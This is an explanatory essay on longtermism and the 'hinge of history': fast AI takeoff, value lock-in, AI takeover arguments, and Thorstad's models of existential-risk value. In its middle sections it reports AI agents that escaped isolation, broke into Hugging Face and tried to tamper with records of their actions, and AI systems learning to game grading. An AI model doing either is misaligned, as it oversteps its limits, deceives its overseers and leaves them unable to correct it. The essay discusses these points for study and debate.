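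In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds to readers who objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. He thinks this is conceivable but would transform society far more than anything in history so far. Either way, growth like today's is unlikely to last 10,000 years. He infers that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. If AI causes an economic explosion, this century could be the fastest of all.

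MacAskill thinks rapid growth is the best argument for the hypothesis. If a few critical technologies determine humanity's future, people are more likely to reach one of them when they are inventing things quickly. He reasons that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000 years or so that include our own time. Each of those hundred centuries would then have a 0.1% chance if we spread the probability evenly, which is ten times the 1 in 10,000 we started with. If we were certain that the most influential century was one of the hundred, each would have a 1% chance, and we would reach even odds with evidence that is 99 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

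This makes the hypothesis much less far-fetched, but it does not favour this century over the next few dozen. In Karnofsky's *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, an imaginary reader has a similar reaction and asks him to call back in a few thousand years. Karnofsky replies that a few thousand years are short compared with the history of our species and its possible future. That is a good answer for someone trying to understand where we stand in history, but a donor choosing between this century and the next needs a more precise one.

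We also seem to live very early in humanity's history. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argues that AI could lead within this century to technology for settling the galaxy, and that whoever controls the process might fix the values of the galaxy's societies for billions of years. This is his main reason for thinking ours could be the most important century. He doubted the idea for years because it seemed more likely that he had delusions of grandeur.

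Karnofsky changed his mind partly because the alternatives also seem strange. If settling the galaxy takes another 100,000 years, the delay is too small to see on a timeline of the galaxy, and we are still among the very first people who will ever live. People may also never settle it, perhaps because space settlement is impossible, humanity destroys itself, or hidden aliens intervene. He thinks such possibilities add up to more than 50%, but he finds it hard to be confident that one of them is true. Whatever happens next, it is strange to find ourselves in an empty galaxy that we may be able to fill.

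Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020) that most of the improbability MacAskill identifies comes from our living early. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, a random person has only a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being among the first hundred billion, yet we seem to be roughly that early. Shlegeris estimates that about a tenth of the people born so far are alive now, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first hundred billion people.

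Shlegeris also sees independent reasons to expect early times to be influential. A small population on one planet can die out more easily than one spread across the stars, and a civilisation that lasts a very long time must have made itself safe at some point. MacAskill accepts part of this and adds that resources today are a large share of all that civilisation has, and that people on one planet can communicate almost instantly, which lets one group affect everyone. But he notes that settling other planets would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, and that humanity might remain in the solar system for tens of thousands of years.

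In 2019 MacAskill estimated that these general features of our time raised the probability of the hypothesis to between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the figures made-up and unstable. His estimate excludes the specific evidence about AI. Karnofsky argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that because our century is so unusual, a forecast of transformative AI within a few decades needs less extraordinary evidence than it might seem to. However, AI could transform the economy without making this century the most important one. If nine more revolutions of the same size followed, there would be no obvious reason to consider ours the most important of the ten.

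### Mistakes and simulations

Evidence that we are early and influential can also make us doubt that we have understood our situation. MacAskill prefers the simplest explanation, which is that we are mistaken. We may be overestimating the risks, or there may be no vast future to influence. Shlegeris points out that if nuclear weapons alone create a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and later centuries are no safer, humanity is unlikely to last much more than a thousand centuries. We have better evidence about present dangers than about the length of the future, so someone who thinks our century is typical has more reason to conclude that the future will be short than that the dangers are tiny.

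People can also go wrong by doubting that their own time is important. One reader of MacAskill's essay pointed to the Roman poet Lucretius, who saw that the arts were still improving and concluded that the world must be young. Isaac Newton apparently explained the many recent inventions of his day by supposing that humanity was recovering from a catastrophe. Both accepted a false account of the past instead of the correct explanation, which was that progress had become unusually fast.

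A stranger explanation for why our time seems so influential is that we live in a computer simulation. Historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. If our descendants can simulate their ancestors in detail, they may likewise run many simulations of the most influential period and few of the others. Most people who seem to live in that period would then be simulated. MacAskill argued in 2019 that this weakens the case for reducing existential risk, because a simulated world probably has a short future, and saving it may achieve nothing if its makers can run another.

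Shulman replied with an example. Suppose that people at the real hinge of history can affect 10⁶⁰ future lives, and that their descendants simulate each of those people 10⁵⁰ times. If the simulated people think exactly as the originals do, they will all make the same choice. If they all follow a policy of trying to protect the future, the originals will affect 10⁶⁰ real lives, ten billion times the number of simulated copies. The policy is therefore worth following even though nearly everyone who follows it is simulated.

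This reply works if each person chooses as though choosing for all the copies. Someone who counts only the effects of their own action has to multiply the 10⁶⁰ lives by a chance of about 1 in 10⁵⁰ of being an original. The result is still ten billion lives, but a less influential period with far fewer simulations could offer more. In Shulman's example, people in an ordinary period affect 10⁵⁵ lives and have 10⁴² simulations each, so the same calculation gives ten trillion. Philosophers disagree about which way of choosing is rational. The argument also needs assumptions about what our descendants will be able and willing to simulate, and there is hardly any evidence for these. MacAskill himself was reluctant to rely on it.

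### The next thousand years

For someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it, the relevant comparison is between the present and the times their savings could realistically reach. They cannot send money to the past, and probably cannot keep it safe for a million years. Most of this debate, however, compares our time with every other time, including the past and the extremely distant future.

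MacAskill considers a version of the hypothesis limited to the next 1,000 years. If each of those ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a prior probability of 10%. Evidence nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would then make the odds even, compared with about 10,000 times in the example of 10,000 centuries. He argues that the hypothesis is still unlikely before considering the evidence, and that living early, on one planet and during rapid growth would make the next few centuries about as influential as ours. He is right about those three features, but evidence that a decisive technology will arrive within decades does favour our century over the next.

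Altruists can decide how to divide their spending over time without being certain which time is best. They usually take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of spending does less good. Shulman notes that, under one common assumption about how quickly returns diminish, altruists should spend ten times as much at a time that is ten times as influential, but still spend something at other times. MacAskill likewise favours a mixture of acting now and preparing for later. He also thinks that even a 0.1% chance that we live at the most influential time might justify substantial work on present risks, because so much would be at stake.

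Saving is also risky, because governments may seize a large fund or its trustees' goals may change. Shlegeris adds that the low prior counts against saving too. If money can grow thousands of times over, people who live early can do far more good by investing than almost anyone who lives later. That would make them exceptionally important, which is unlikely under the same prior. He distinguishes saving for an unknown purpose from preparing for a particular event, for example by training researchers to be ready when much more powerful AI arrives. Such preparation makes sense only if people can roughly predict when the event will happen.

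MacAskill has since become less sceptical. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he discussed where his earlier views on AI timelines and the hinge of history had gone wrong, and he now believes we are entering one of the most critical periods in human history. This is weaker than the claim that no other period will ever be as influential, but it can still justify spending now. If AI settles within a few decades who holds power or which values prevail, a fund that opens in two hundred years will be too late to affect the outcome, however much it has grown.

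## Would a fast takeoff make the present decisive?

The lock-in argument that we live at a pivotal time requires four things to be true: a fast takeoff will come soon, its outcome will last, people today can change that outcome, and no other period offers as much leverage.

The evidence for an early takeoff has grown stronger. AI progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in pace, although nobody knows whether the acceleration will compound. MacAskill changed his mind about the importance of our time largely because he now expects powerful AI sooner. He told 80,000 Hours that his earlier scepticism had rested on broad trends, such as a century of steady technological progress. He has since informally compared people who forecast from broad trends with people who model the causes behind them, and found that the second group did better on the coronavirus in early 2020, the growth of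 solar power and the progress of AI.

He wishes he had kept score more formally, and a few successes picked out afterwards are weak evidence for a general method. His other, more specific reason is that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expects unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. This is a reason to expect powerful AI soon, but it doesn't show that any changes AI makes will last.

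### Effects that do not fade

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, disputes the assumption, held by many longtermists, that the effects of most actions fade over the centuries, with extinction as the great exception. The lock-in argument requires events that could easily have gone differently and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. People must also be able to predict whether those effects will make the future better or worse. A rule about which side of the road to drive on could last for a thousand years without anyone being able to predict whether its effects would be good or bad.

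MacAskill doubts that extinction is such an exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the region has a one in four chance of staying empty. Extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, so preventing it would help the distant future only if our replacements would not be much better than us.

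An AI takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation too, made up of AI systems. Someone who calls that outcome bad for the distant future is judging that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. They then have no obvious reason to dismiss similar judgements, such as those about which country should lead the world after superintelligence.

### Would AI want to take over?

An AI that seized control and could not be removed would directly determine the future. The usual reason to expect an AI to try this is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom helped develop. Power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek it.

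Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is too weak to show that AI would take over. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A takeover requires an AI that wants power so much, and cares so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

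Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, compare the options that different choices leave open. Suppose an AI can end up in one of three states, A, B and "shut down", worth 3, 2 and 1 points to it in some order. There are six ways to assign the points, and being shut down is the best outcome in only two of them. In this sense, staying switched on is better for "most" goals.

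Thorstad replies that counting possible goals gives little evidence about which goals a trained AI will have. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her did not get those values at random, and the many other ways to harm her, such as blackmail or murder, do not make harm more likely. He also imagines adding a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an AI can count sheep forever but can never leave. By the same counting, most AI systems would choose to go there, so either the danger has an easy fix or counting is a bad guide to behaviour.

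This is a convincing objection to the theorems as predictions, but Thorstad's case against serious misalignment is less convincing. He accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals, and mentions an AI that was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks capable language models understand human values too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

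An AI's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do when working on a task. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, involving roughly 1,200 of its AI agents. The agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from each other, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This was far from an attempt to rule the world, but it shows that agents can cross clear limits in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

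Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he now sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that companies reward AI systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. Thorstad's objection to the theorems does not affect this argument, which concerns how people train AI and makes no claim about most possible goals. The argument still does not answer Thorstad's other question of whether a habit of gaming tests would grow into a willingness to disempower humanity.

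### People who seize power with AI

AI could lead to lock-in even if it had no goals of its own. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would no longer need these people. The same technology could help a general, an elected leader or a company stage a coup.

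A fast takeoff makes this more likely because it can turn a small lead into a large one. If two economies both grow exponentially at the same rate and one is a year ahead, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio forever. In faster-than-exponential growth, the ratio increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²), with a rival one unit of time ahead on the same curve:

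size of leader ÷ size of follower = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's when t is 1 and about 150 times as large when t is 2, even though the follower has made no mistakes.

The spread of technology might prevent such a gap. Chan and colleagues list this as one reason an intelligence explosion might have milder effects than they fear. They cite an estimate that openly available AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But if progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the followers would be behind by what now takes more than three years to achieve. The companies could also keep their best systems secret.

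### Rules that enforce themselves

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass within a few years of Mary's death. Forethought's essay cites both queens as evidence that people with power try to entrench their beliefs, but they are also evidence that such attempts fail, often because the ruler dies.

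MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Following an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, he describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives that AI control of the army and police, or designs all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
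3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original AI to check that newer versions have kept the same goals.

The last step would be like asking James Madison what he meant by a clause of the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

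People might also make their values permanent. A ruler could live indefinitely, or train an AI to imitate their personality and staff the government with copies of it. Parents might choose their children's moral beliefs, and a zealot might alter their own brain so that no evidence could change their mind. Since most new minds would probably be digital, their makers could design them to approve of the regime, and a dictatorship that did this would have no need to spy on its citizens.

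Settling space could lock in the distribution of power without any such plan. Sending ten billion one-kilogram probes to other galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the sun produces in a minute. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, its first owners could keep it for as long as they liked. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

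### Why lock-in might fail

All of this requires extraordinary stability. A regime with a 0.1% chance of falling each year has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. No government in history has come close to being that secure, and one could reasonably expect the future to be as changeable as the past.

MacAskill answers that past upheaval doesn't rule out lasting stability, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. He expects the causes of past upheavals to weaken. Death would no longer remove rulers, better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, and new inventions would become rare once people had discovered nearly everything useful. Rulers also wouldn't need perfect security from the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", they might use 10 years in power to secure another 20, and then another 40.

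Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each one. Ten periods last about 10,000 years, and the rulers have a 35% chance of surviving them all. They have about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, which takes 27 periods. But these odds depend on the yearly risk of losing power halving with every period. By the tenth, the rulers would have to keep that risk to about 0.002% despite rivals, accidents and anything about the world they had failed to understand.

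The plan for a permanent constitution also works only if its makers can give an AI exactly the goals they want and keep those goals fixed while it learns, which nobody knows how to do today. If nobody ever learns how, the danger is AI takeover rather than a permanent constitution. People could also use the same skill to build AI that protects elections and lets later generations amend their laws. A dictator might also step down or reconsider, though MacAskill expects a person who never faces criticism to reflect less.

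In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. That is a fair correction to "forever", but a billion years would be most of the time that Earth can still support life. Hanson also notes a tension in MacAskill's position. MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to limit competition between values, so that no culture takes over too early, but such a power might also be able to impose its own values.

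### What can wait for better AI

People today might have little useful to do even if lasting outcomes are at stake. If superintelligent AI shares human goals, it could solve the remaining problems, and if it doesn't, other preparations may not matter.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can wait, but identify several kinds that cannot. Some will arrive before AI is good enough to deal with them. Others have solutions that will no longer be available by then. Work today can also affect when people get help from superintelligent AI, who gets that help and what kind of advice the AI gives.

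| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Yes | AI will soon do far more of this than people could |
| Governing nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late in the takeoff |
| Preventing a coup that uses AI | No | Moderately capable AI may be enough, and the winners would control later systems |
| Setting rules for resources in space | No | Countries may reach new agreements around 2027, and the last major treaty has stood for nearly 60 years |
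| Sharing power between the United States and China | No | Each side has a reason to agree only while it might lose |

The last row shows most clearly how an opportunity could close. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first part of a vast fortune is worth much more to it than the rest. Both countries could therefore gain from promising to share. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to promise.

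However, such opportunities may be out of reach in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible. A country with overwhelming power could also ignore a treaty on space or weapons that it had signed when it was weaker. Their examples show that some work is urgent if it can succeed at all, but they don't show that people today have great leverage.

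### Leverage for whom, and when?

The faster the takeoff, the fewer people could influence it while it was happening. Politicians and chief executives usually keep their posts for years, so those in office when a takeoff of a few months began would probably still be there at the end. AI researchers can now pressure their employers by refusing to work on dangerous projects, but they would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs. Voters, journalists and philosophers would have to act beforehand, by affecting who held power and what rules those people had to follow.

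Rapid change makes it hard to act in advance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's 2022 paper gives this as a reason longtermists might have less influence during rapid growth, since unpredictable change disrupts very long-term projects. MacAskill's experience suggests that early work can still matter. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he found frustrating and expected to have little effect. He now calls that work enormously influential. The book changed the debate about AI, but it is much harder to tell whether it made a good outcome more likely.

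If early work matters that much, the best opportunities may already have passed. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution might turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AI then enforces institutions based on the liberal values they wrote down. They could not have known this in 1787, so by MacAskill's definitions their time would have been pivotal but not especially influential.

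The decisive moment could also come later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes beyond the solar system for now, so that people could first think about the question with the help of superintelligent AI. If the agreement held, the people who eventually made the decision would know more than we do and have at least as much at stake. Successful efforts to leave such decisions for later would make the present less decisive.

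In Forethought's essay, MacAskill roughly estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If the future were now equally likely to be wonderful or worthless, a fall of a third would be like this century's events shifting the odds to about 79–21 in one direction or the other.

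A third of the variance would be an enormous share for one century to settle. If 10,000 centuries each settled an equal share, ours would settle 0.01%. But the estimate leaves two-thirds of the variance for later, and the next century might settle half. It therefore supports the claim that we live at one of the most important times, but doesn't show that this period offers more leverage than any other.

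### Four possible takeoffs

Imagining the same technology arriving in different ways helps to separate the effect of speed from the effect of lock-in.

| Takeoff | Does it fix a lasting outcome? | Who could influence the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and soon | Yes, within months | A few insiders, and people who prepared beforehand |
| Slow and soon | Yes, over decades | Many people, for much longer |
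| Fast but distant | Yes, in the next century | Mostly people not yet born |
| Fast without lock-in | No | Nobody, since people can still change the outcome later |

In the first case, AI reaches human level in 2028 and is far beyond it by the end of the year. One government uses it to disarm all the others and writes a constitution that AI will enforce. This scenario best fits the lock-in argument. Yet most people alive in 2028 would have no say in the outcome, and their best chance to affect it would be in the few years before.

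Now suppose the same progress takes from 2028 to 2058, and nobody stages a coup. Companies, armies and governments hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better and their competitors are doing the same. Each step is voluntary, but people gradually lose control, and by 2058 they can no longer take it back. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a scenario of this kind by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. The present would still be decisive in this slow takeoff, but more people would have had influence than in a fast one, and for a time they could have corrected their mistakes.

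In the third case, AI progress stalls for a century and then takes off within three months in 2150. The outcome could be just as permanent as in the first case, but the people of the 2140s would be much better placed than we are to affect it. They would know which companies and governments mattered, and what the technology could do. We could leave them savings, treaties and ideas, but these might no longer be useful.

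Finally, suppose AI takes off in 2028, but several countries develop it within weeks of each other. Medicine and mathematics advance by a century in a few years. The countries keep their elections and courts, and they agree to share out resources in space for fixed terms instead of permanently. In 2100 people are still revising their laws and arguing about their values. This would be one of the most eventful periods in history, but it would decide little about the distant future. The fixed terms matter because a stalemate between well-defended powers could otherwise lock in whatever each of them owned.

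The slow case shows that the present could be decisive without a fast takeoff, and the last two cases show that a fast takeoff is not enough to make it so. Speed still affects the odds, because a faster takeoff makes a decisive lead more likely and gives people less time to notice a mistake, but it also leaves fewer people able to do anything about either.

### Proposals to slow it down

Slowing an intelligence explosion would give more people a chance to influence it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, or requiring adequate safety measures before a company expands its automated research. Governments would also need ways to check that companies and other countries were complying, and procedures for pausing particular research projects in data centres. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system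 could let a government slow every company except its favourite. This could cause the concentration of power that the system was meant to prevent.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

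Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others, but he doubted that perplexity was the right measure, because it misses much of what makes AI systems capable and companies could easily game it. A limit based on perplexity would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. If Christiano is right about the danger of rewarding AI for high scores, the limit could make the systems it allows less trustworthy.

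Any agreement between competitors also carries legal risks. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider other ways to slow the fastest period. A leading country or alliance could build a large enough lead that it could proceed cautiously. This would work only if the leader did slow down, and it requires an imbalance of power that makes lock-in more likely. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier. Better algorithms today would leave fewer improvements for automated researchers to find later, so progress would be spread over a longer period and peak at a lower speed. But people would have less time to prepare before the explosion began, and most people's influence comes from preparing.

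## If the danger is high only for now, how much is it worth to reduce it?

A fast takeoff could also matter because people might not survive it. Ord estimates the risk for this century at one in six, close to the 19% median estimate for human extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. Most people who accept such figures conclude that reducing the risk must be enormously valuable, a view called the astronomical value thesis. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high estimates of risk usually count against this thesis.

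### If the danger never ends

Thorstad starts with a simple model that Ord devised. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) names it after both Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, who wrote an early exposition of it. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same existential risk, r. (Here r is a probability, unrelated to returns to research effort.) It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value happens afterwards.

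A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. The project is worth f·v, whatever the risk was to begin with. Here is what happens when the project halves the risk:

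| Risk per century | Fall in this century's risk | Value of surviving this century | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 500v | 0.5v |

When the risk is high, halving it prevents more catastrophes, but preventing each one saves less, because another will probably follow soon. The two effects cancel exactly, so high risk doesn't make the work more valuable. People who expect it to are overlooking the second effect.

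Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century, though that is still a great deal. If ten billion people live in a century, cutting its risk by 1% of its level is worth as much as 100 million lives. But most projects can achieve far less. Cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

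### Three attempts to raise the value

Halving a risk of 20% is probably harder than halving a risk of 2%, so comparing the two may be unfair. Thorstad therefore also considers absolute reductions, such as from 20% to 19%. An absolute reduction of f is worth f·v/r, so a reduction of a given size is worth less if the risk is high now. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it is 20%. Removing this century's risk entirely is still worth only v.

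Later centuries might also be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad first lets value grow linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. A relative cut of f is then worth f·v/r. If value grows quadratically, the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, and the cut is worth f·v(2 − r)/r². He also considers cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation that spread through space in every direction at a constant speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

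| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes reducing the risk more valuable however high the risk is, but it raises that value far more for optimists than for pessimists. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% should value the reduction about 10,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%.

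The last attempt supposes that people today could reduce the risk in every future century, perhaps by founding very durable institutions. If they cut it by a fraction f in all centuries, the gain is:

f/(1 − f) × v/r

The value of reducing risk in every century has no upper limit, because removing all risk forever would make the future infinitely valuable. But if the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth only five-ninths of v, the value of one century, and even a 90% cut is worth 45v. Thorstad also doubts that an institution founded today would still be reducing risk in a million years.

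A constant danger has the same effect as a discount rate. If the danger is 20% per century, each year counts for about 0.2% less than the year before, because humanity is less likely to reach it. Many philosophers reject the idea that a benefit matters less just because it comes later. Thorstad points out that critics of longtermism don't need that idea if the danger is high and stays high.

### If the danger ends

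The thesis fares much better if the risk later falls. In Thorstad's time of perils model, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, which we can call s. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

f·v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is at most f·v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be very large.

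Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% per century from then on. A safe future is then worth 9,999v, and humanity has a 64% chance of reaching it (0.8 × 0.8). A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises that chance to 65.6% (0.82 × 0.8). The extra 1.6 percentage points are worth about 160v (0.016 × 9,999v).

If the peril lasts twenty centuries, humanity has only a 1.15% chance of surviving it, and the same project raises this to 1.18%. The project is then worth about 3v. Thorstad calculates its value for other cases too:

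| Risk per century after the peril | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

If the peril never ends, the project is worth 0.1v, as in the simple model. So the astronomical value thesis holds only if the peril is short and the later risk is very low. Even a large fall in risk, from 20% to 1% per century, would make the project worth only 1.6v after a peril of just two centuries.

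Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should do a lot to improve their chances, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and should try to enjoy the time they have.

In this model, the common intuition that greater danger makes the work more urgent is correct only if the peril is short. If the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20v when the perilous risk is 2%, and 160v when it is 20%. If the peril lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth about 14v at 2% and 3v at 20%. The value of reaching safety rises with the perilous risk until that risk reaches 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the peril lasts, and then falls.

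### Other catastrophes and sudden growth

Thorstad doubts that including catastrophes other than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship, would make reducing the risk more important. A short calculation supports him. Suppose the world after a catastrophe has a fixed total value D, which may be negative. If the risk never falls to zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen with probability 1, so the total includes D whether or not anyone acts today. The project can only add good centuries before the catastrophe, so its value is the same as when the catastrophe is extinction.

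This no longer holds if humanity has a real chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, or if a catastrophe does less harm when it comes later. For example, a tyranny that lasts until the last stars burn out would be shorter if it began later. In either case, preventing a terrible lock-in could be worth much more than Thorstad's models imply.

Faster growth in value is a more serious problem for Thorstad's argument. If the risk is 20% per century and each century is worth at least 25% more than the one before, the expected value of the future is infinite. That requires growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad answers that such growth cannot continue indefinitely, much as Karnofsky argues about the world economy. Thorstad adds that someone a million times richer than he is need not be a million times happier.

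But growth could be rapid for a while and then stop. Suppose every century after this one is worth a million times as much as the present one, because humanity has settled many other star systems. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 80,000v, even if the risk stayed at 20% forever. Thorstad's growth models exclude this case, since even with cubic growth the second century is worth only eight times as much as the first. A fast takeoff followed by rapid settlement of space might produce such a jump.

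Thorstad replies that space settlement would have to begin soon to make much difference, and that demographers expect the human population to shrink. These are reasonable doubts about the jump, but they depend on forecasts of technology and population. The mathematics of risk alone does not show that pessimists must reject the astronomical value thesis unless the danger ends.

### Three disputed mistakes

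*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that well-known estimates of the value of reducing risk are far too high. Its first example is a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who starts from the ten thousand trillion people who could still be born on Earth over the next billion years and infers that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

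Thorstad objects that this treats the reduction as a change in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. If the risk is constant, even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than pessimists think the risk is today. People can reduce the danger in their own century, but they can do very little about the danger ten million years from now.

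*Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that we should assign some real probability to humanity reaching a state of almost no risk, for instance with the help of advanced AI. A project today would not have to create this safety itself to be valuable. If humanity has a 10% chance of becoming safe for a billion years once it survives this century, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is still worth about ten million lives.

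Thorstad's second example concerns background risk, the danger from everything a project does not address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50, less than the roughly $100 that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for the best global health charities.

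If total existential risk is 20% per century, however, people saved from a plague will probably soon die of something else. Thorstad calculates that the cost per year of life saved then rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000. For the same one-century reduction with a total risk of 1% per century, the cost is between $1,800 and $5,000.

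Including background risk is fair, but holding it at 20% for a million years assumes that the time of perils never ends. The correction to Bostrom's figure similarly assumes that high risk continues. So these two "mistakes" show how much published estimates depend on the danger passing, but they give no new reason to doubt that it will.

The third dispute is about how to estimate future population. Longtermists often start from how many people a planet or galaxy could support, while demographers start from how many children people are likely to have. Thorstad reports that if the average settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is two or three times as many as in a century with ten billion lives, so even a perfectly safe future would contain fairly few people.

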